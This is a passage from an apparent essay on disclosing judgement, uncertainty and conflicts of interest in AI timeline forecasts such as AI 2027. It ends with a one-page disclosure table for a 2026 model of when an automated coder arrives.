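In June 2025, after the April model was criticised, Lifland considered adding a prominent disclaimer that it relied on judgement. He had not thought of this before publication, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that such forecasts depend on intuitive estimates. He was reluctant to add the disclaimer because he considered the model fairly informative and thought readers outside his community might conclude that it was useless. He added that his reluctance might be "motivated reasoning toward the choice I made before", and that he had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for the same omission.

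The disclaimer, which appeared in December 2025, says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". The authors think this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The disclaimer was already true in April, when most people read the forecast.

Experiments suggest that forecasters lose little trust by disclosing uncertainty if they are specific, though Lifland's worry was reasonable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of the loss of trust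 came from verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect.

Those were estimates of present facts, mostly with fairly narrow ranges. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder runs from 2027 to 2070, and readers may react differently to a range that wide. The experiments are still evidence for giving numbers rather than a general warning. A disclaimer about the whole model applies equally to METR's measurement of 15 minutes and to the unexplained 10%, so readers can't tell which to doubt.

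Failing to disclose guesswork can also mislead readers. One critic of *AI 2027* worried that people would see pages of elaborate numbers, feel unable to argue with experts, and be persuaded by an inadequate argument. Lifland sympathised, and later guessed that the group should have made the amount of guesswork clearer in its summaries. If readers take a model seriously only because they haven't realised how much of it is judgement, they are giving it more weight than it deserves.

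### Can a disclosure make things worse?

Disclosing an interest may do more harm than disclosing uncertainty. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly, using suggestions from advisers who could study it closely. The advisers' average suggestion was about $16 when they earned money for accurate guesses, about $20 when they earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when the guessers also knew how the advisers were paid.

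The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not enough, and their guesses became less accurate. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because they felt a warning had made exaggeration fair. The same researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), using estimates of house prices.

Later work is more encouraging about disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, so their advice was less biased. This suggests that disclosure helps most when people can still avoid what they would have to disclose.

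A disclosure rule works better if forecasters adopt it before they start. If they know they will have to report whether they looked at the model's output before choosing its parameters, they have a reason not to look. Adding "we may have been subconsciously biased" at the end comes too late to change those choices, and may make forecasters feel that they have dealt with the problem. Readers may then trust them more for their candour without knowing how far to adjust the date. A log of parameter changes is safer because it contains numbers that readers can use to make their own correction.

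Disclosure also takes time. Muehlhauser describes a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell that has 125 endnotes, and thinks that level of detail wouldn't be worth the effort for most analysts. A one-page disclosure is enough for a small model.

### The August 2026 uplift model on one page

The form below covers the three-number model with Kokotajlo's values. A blank means the August post gives no answer. The blanks for the first output and the discarded values matter most, because only the authors can fill them in and readers can't infer the answers from the published numbers.

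| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who made the forecast, and when? | Daniel Kokotajlo, 16 August 2026 |
| What does it forecast? | The Automated Coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Where does the equation come from? | Judged: exponential growth in the excess over 1x, as a reasonable default |
| Uplift now: 2x | Judged, from METR's 1.04x to 1.2x, Anthropic's 4x and a private estimate of 1.7x from Greenblatt |
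| Doubling time: 5 months | Calculated as 3.5 months from staff surveys, then lengthened by judgement |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder: 20x | Judged, by lowering the full model's 32x |
| What range does each parameter have? | |
| What date did he expect beforehand? | Mid-2028, published in April 2026 |
| Did he see outputs before fixing the parameters? | He tried not to; Lifland saw this model's results before setting his own |
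| What was the first output? | |
| Which values did he try and discard? | |
| Which parameter moves the date most? | |
| Can readers change the parameters? | Yes, all three, in a public app |
| What is the model output? | A single date, May 2028 |
| What is his final forecast? | A median of November 2027, one month earlier than the full model, which combines three methods |
| Does the program match the description? | Yes for this case: working the formula by hand also gives May 2028 |
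| Who else checked it before publication? | |
| What evidence would change each parameter? | |
| What interests does he have in the date? | |
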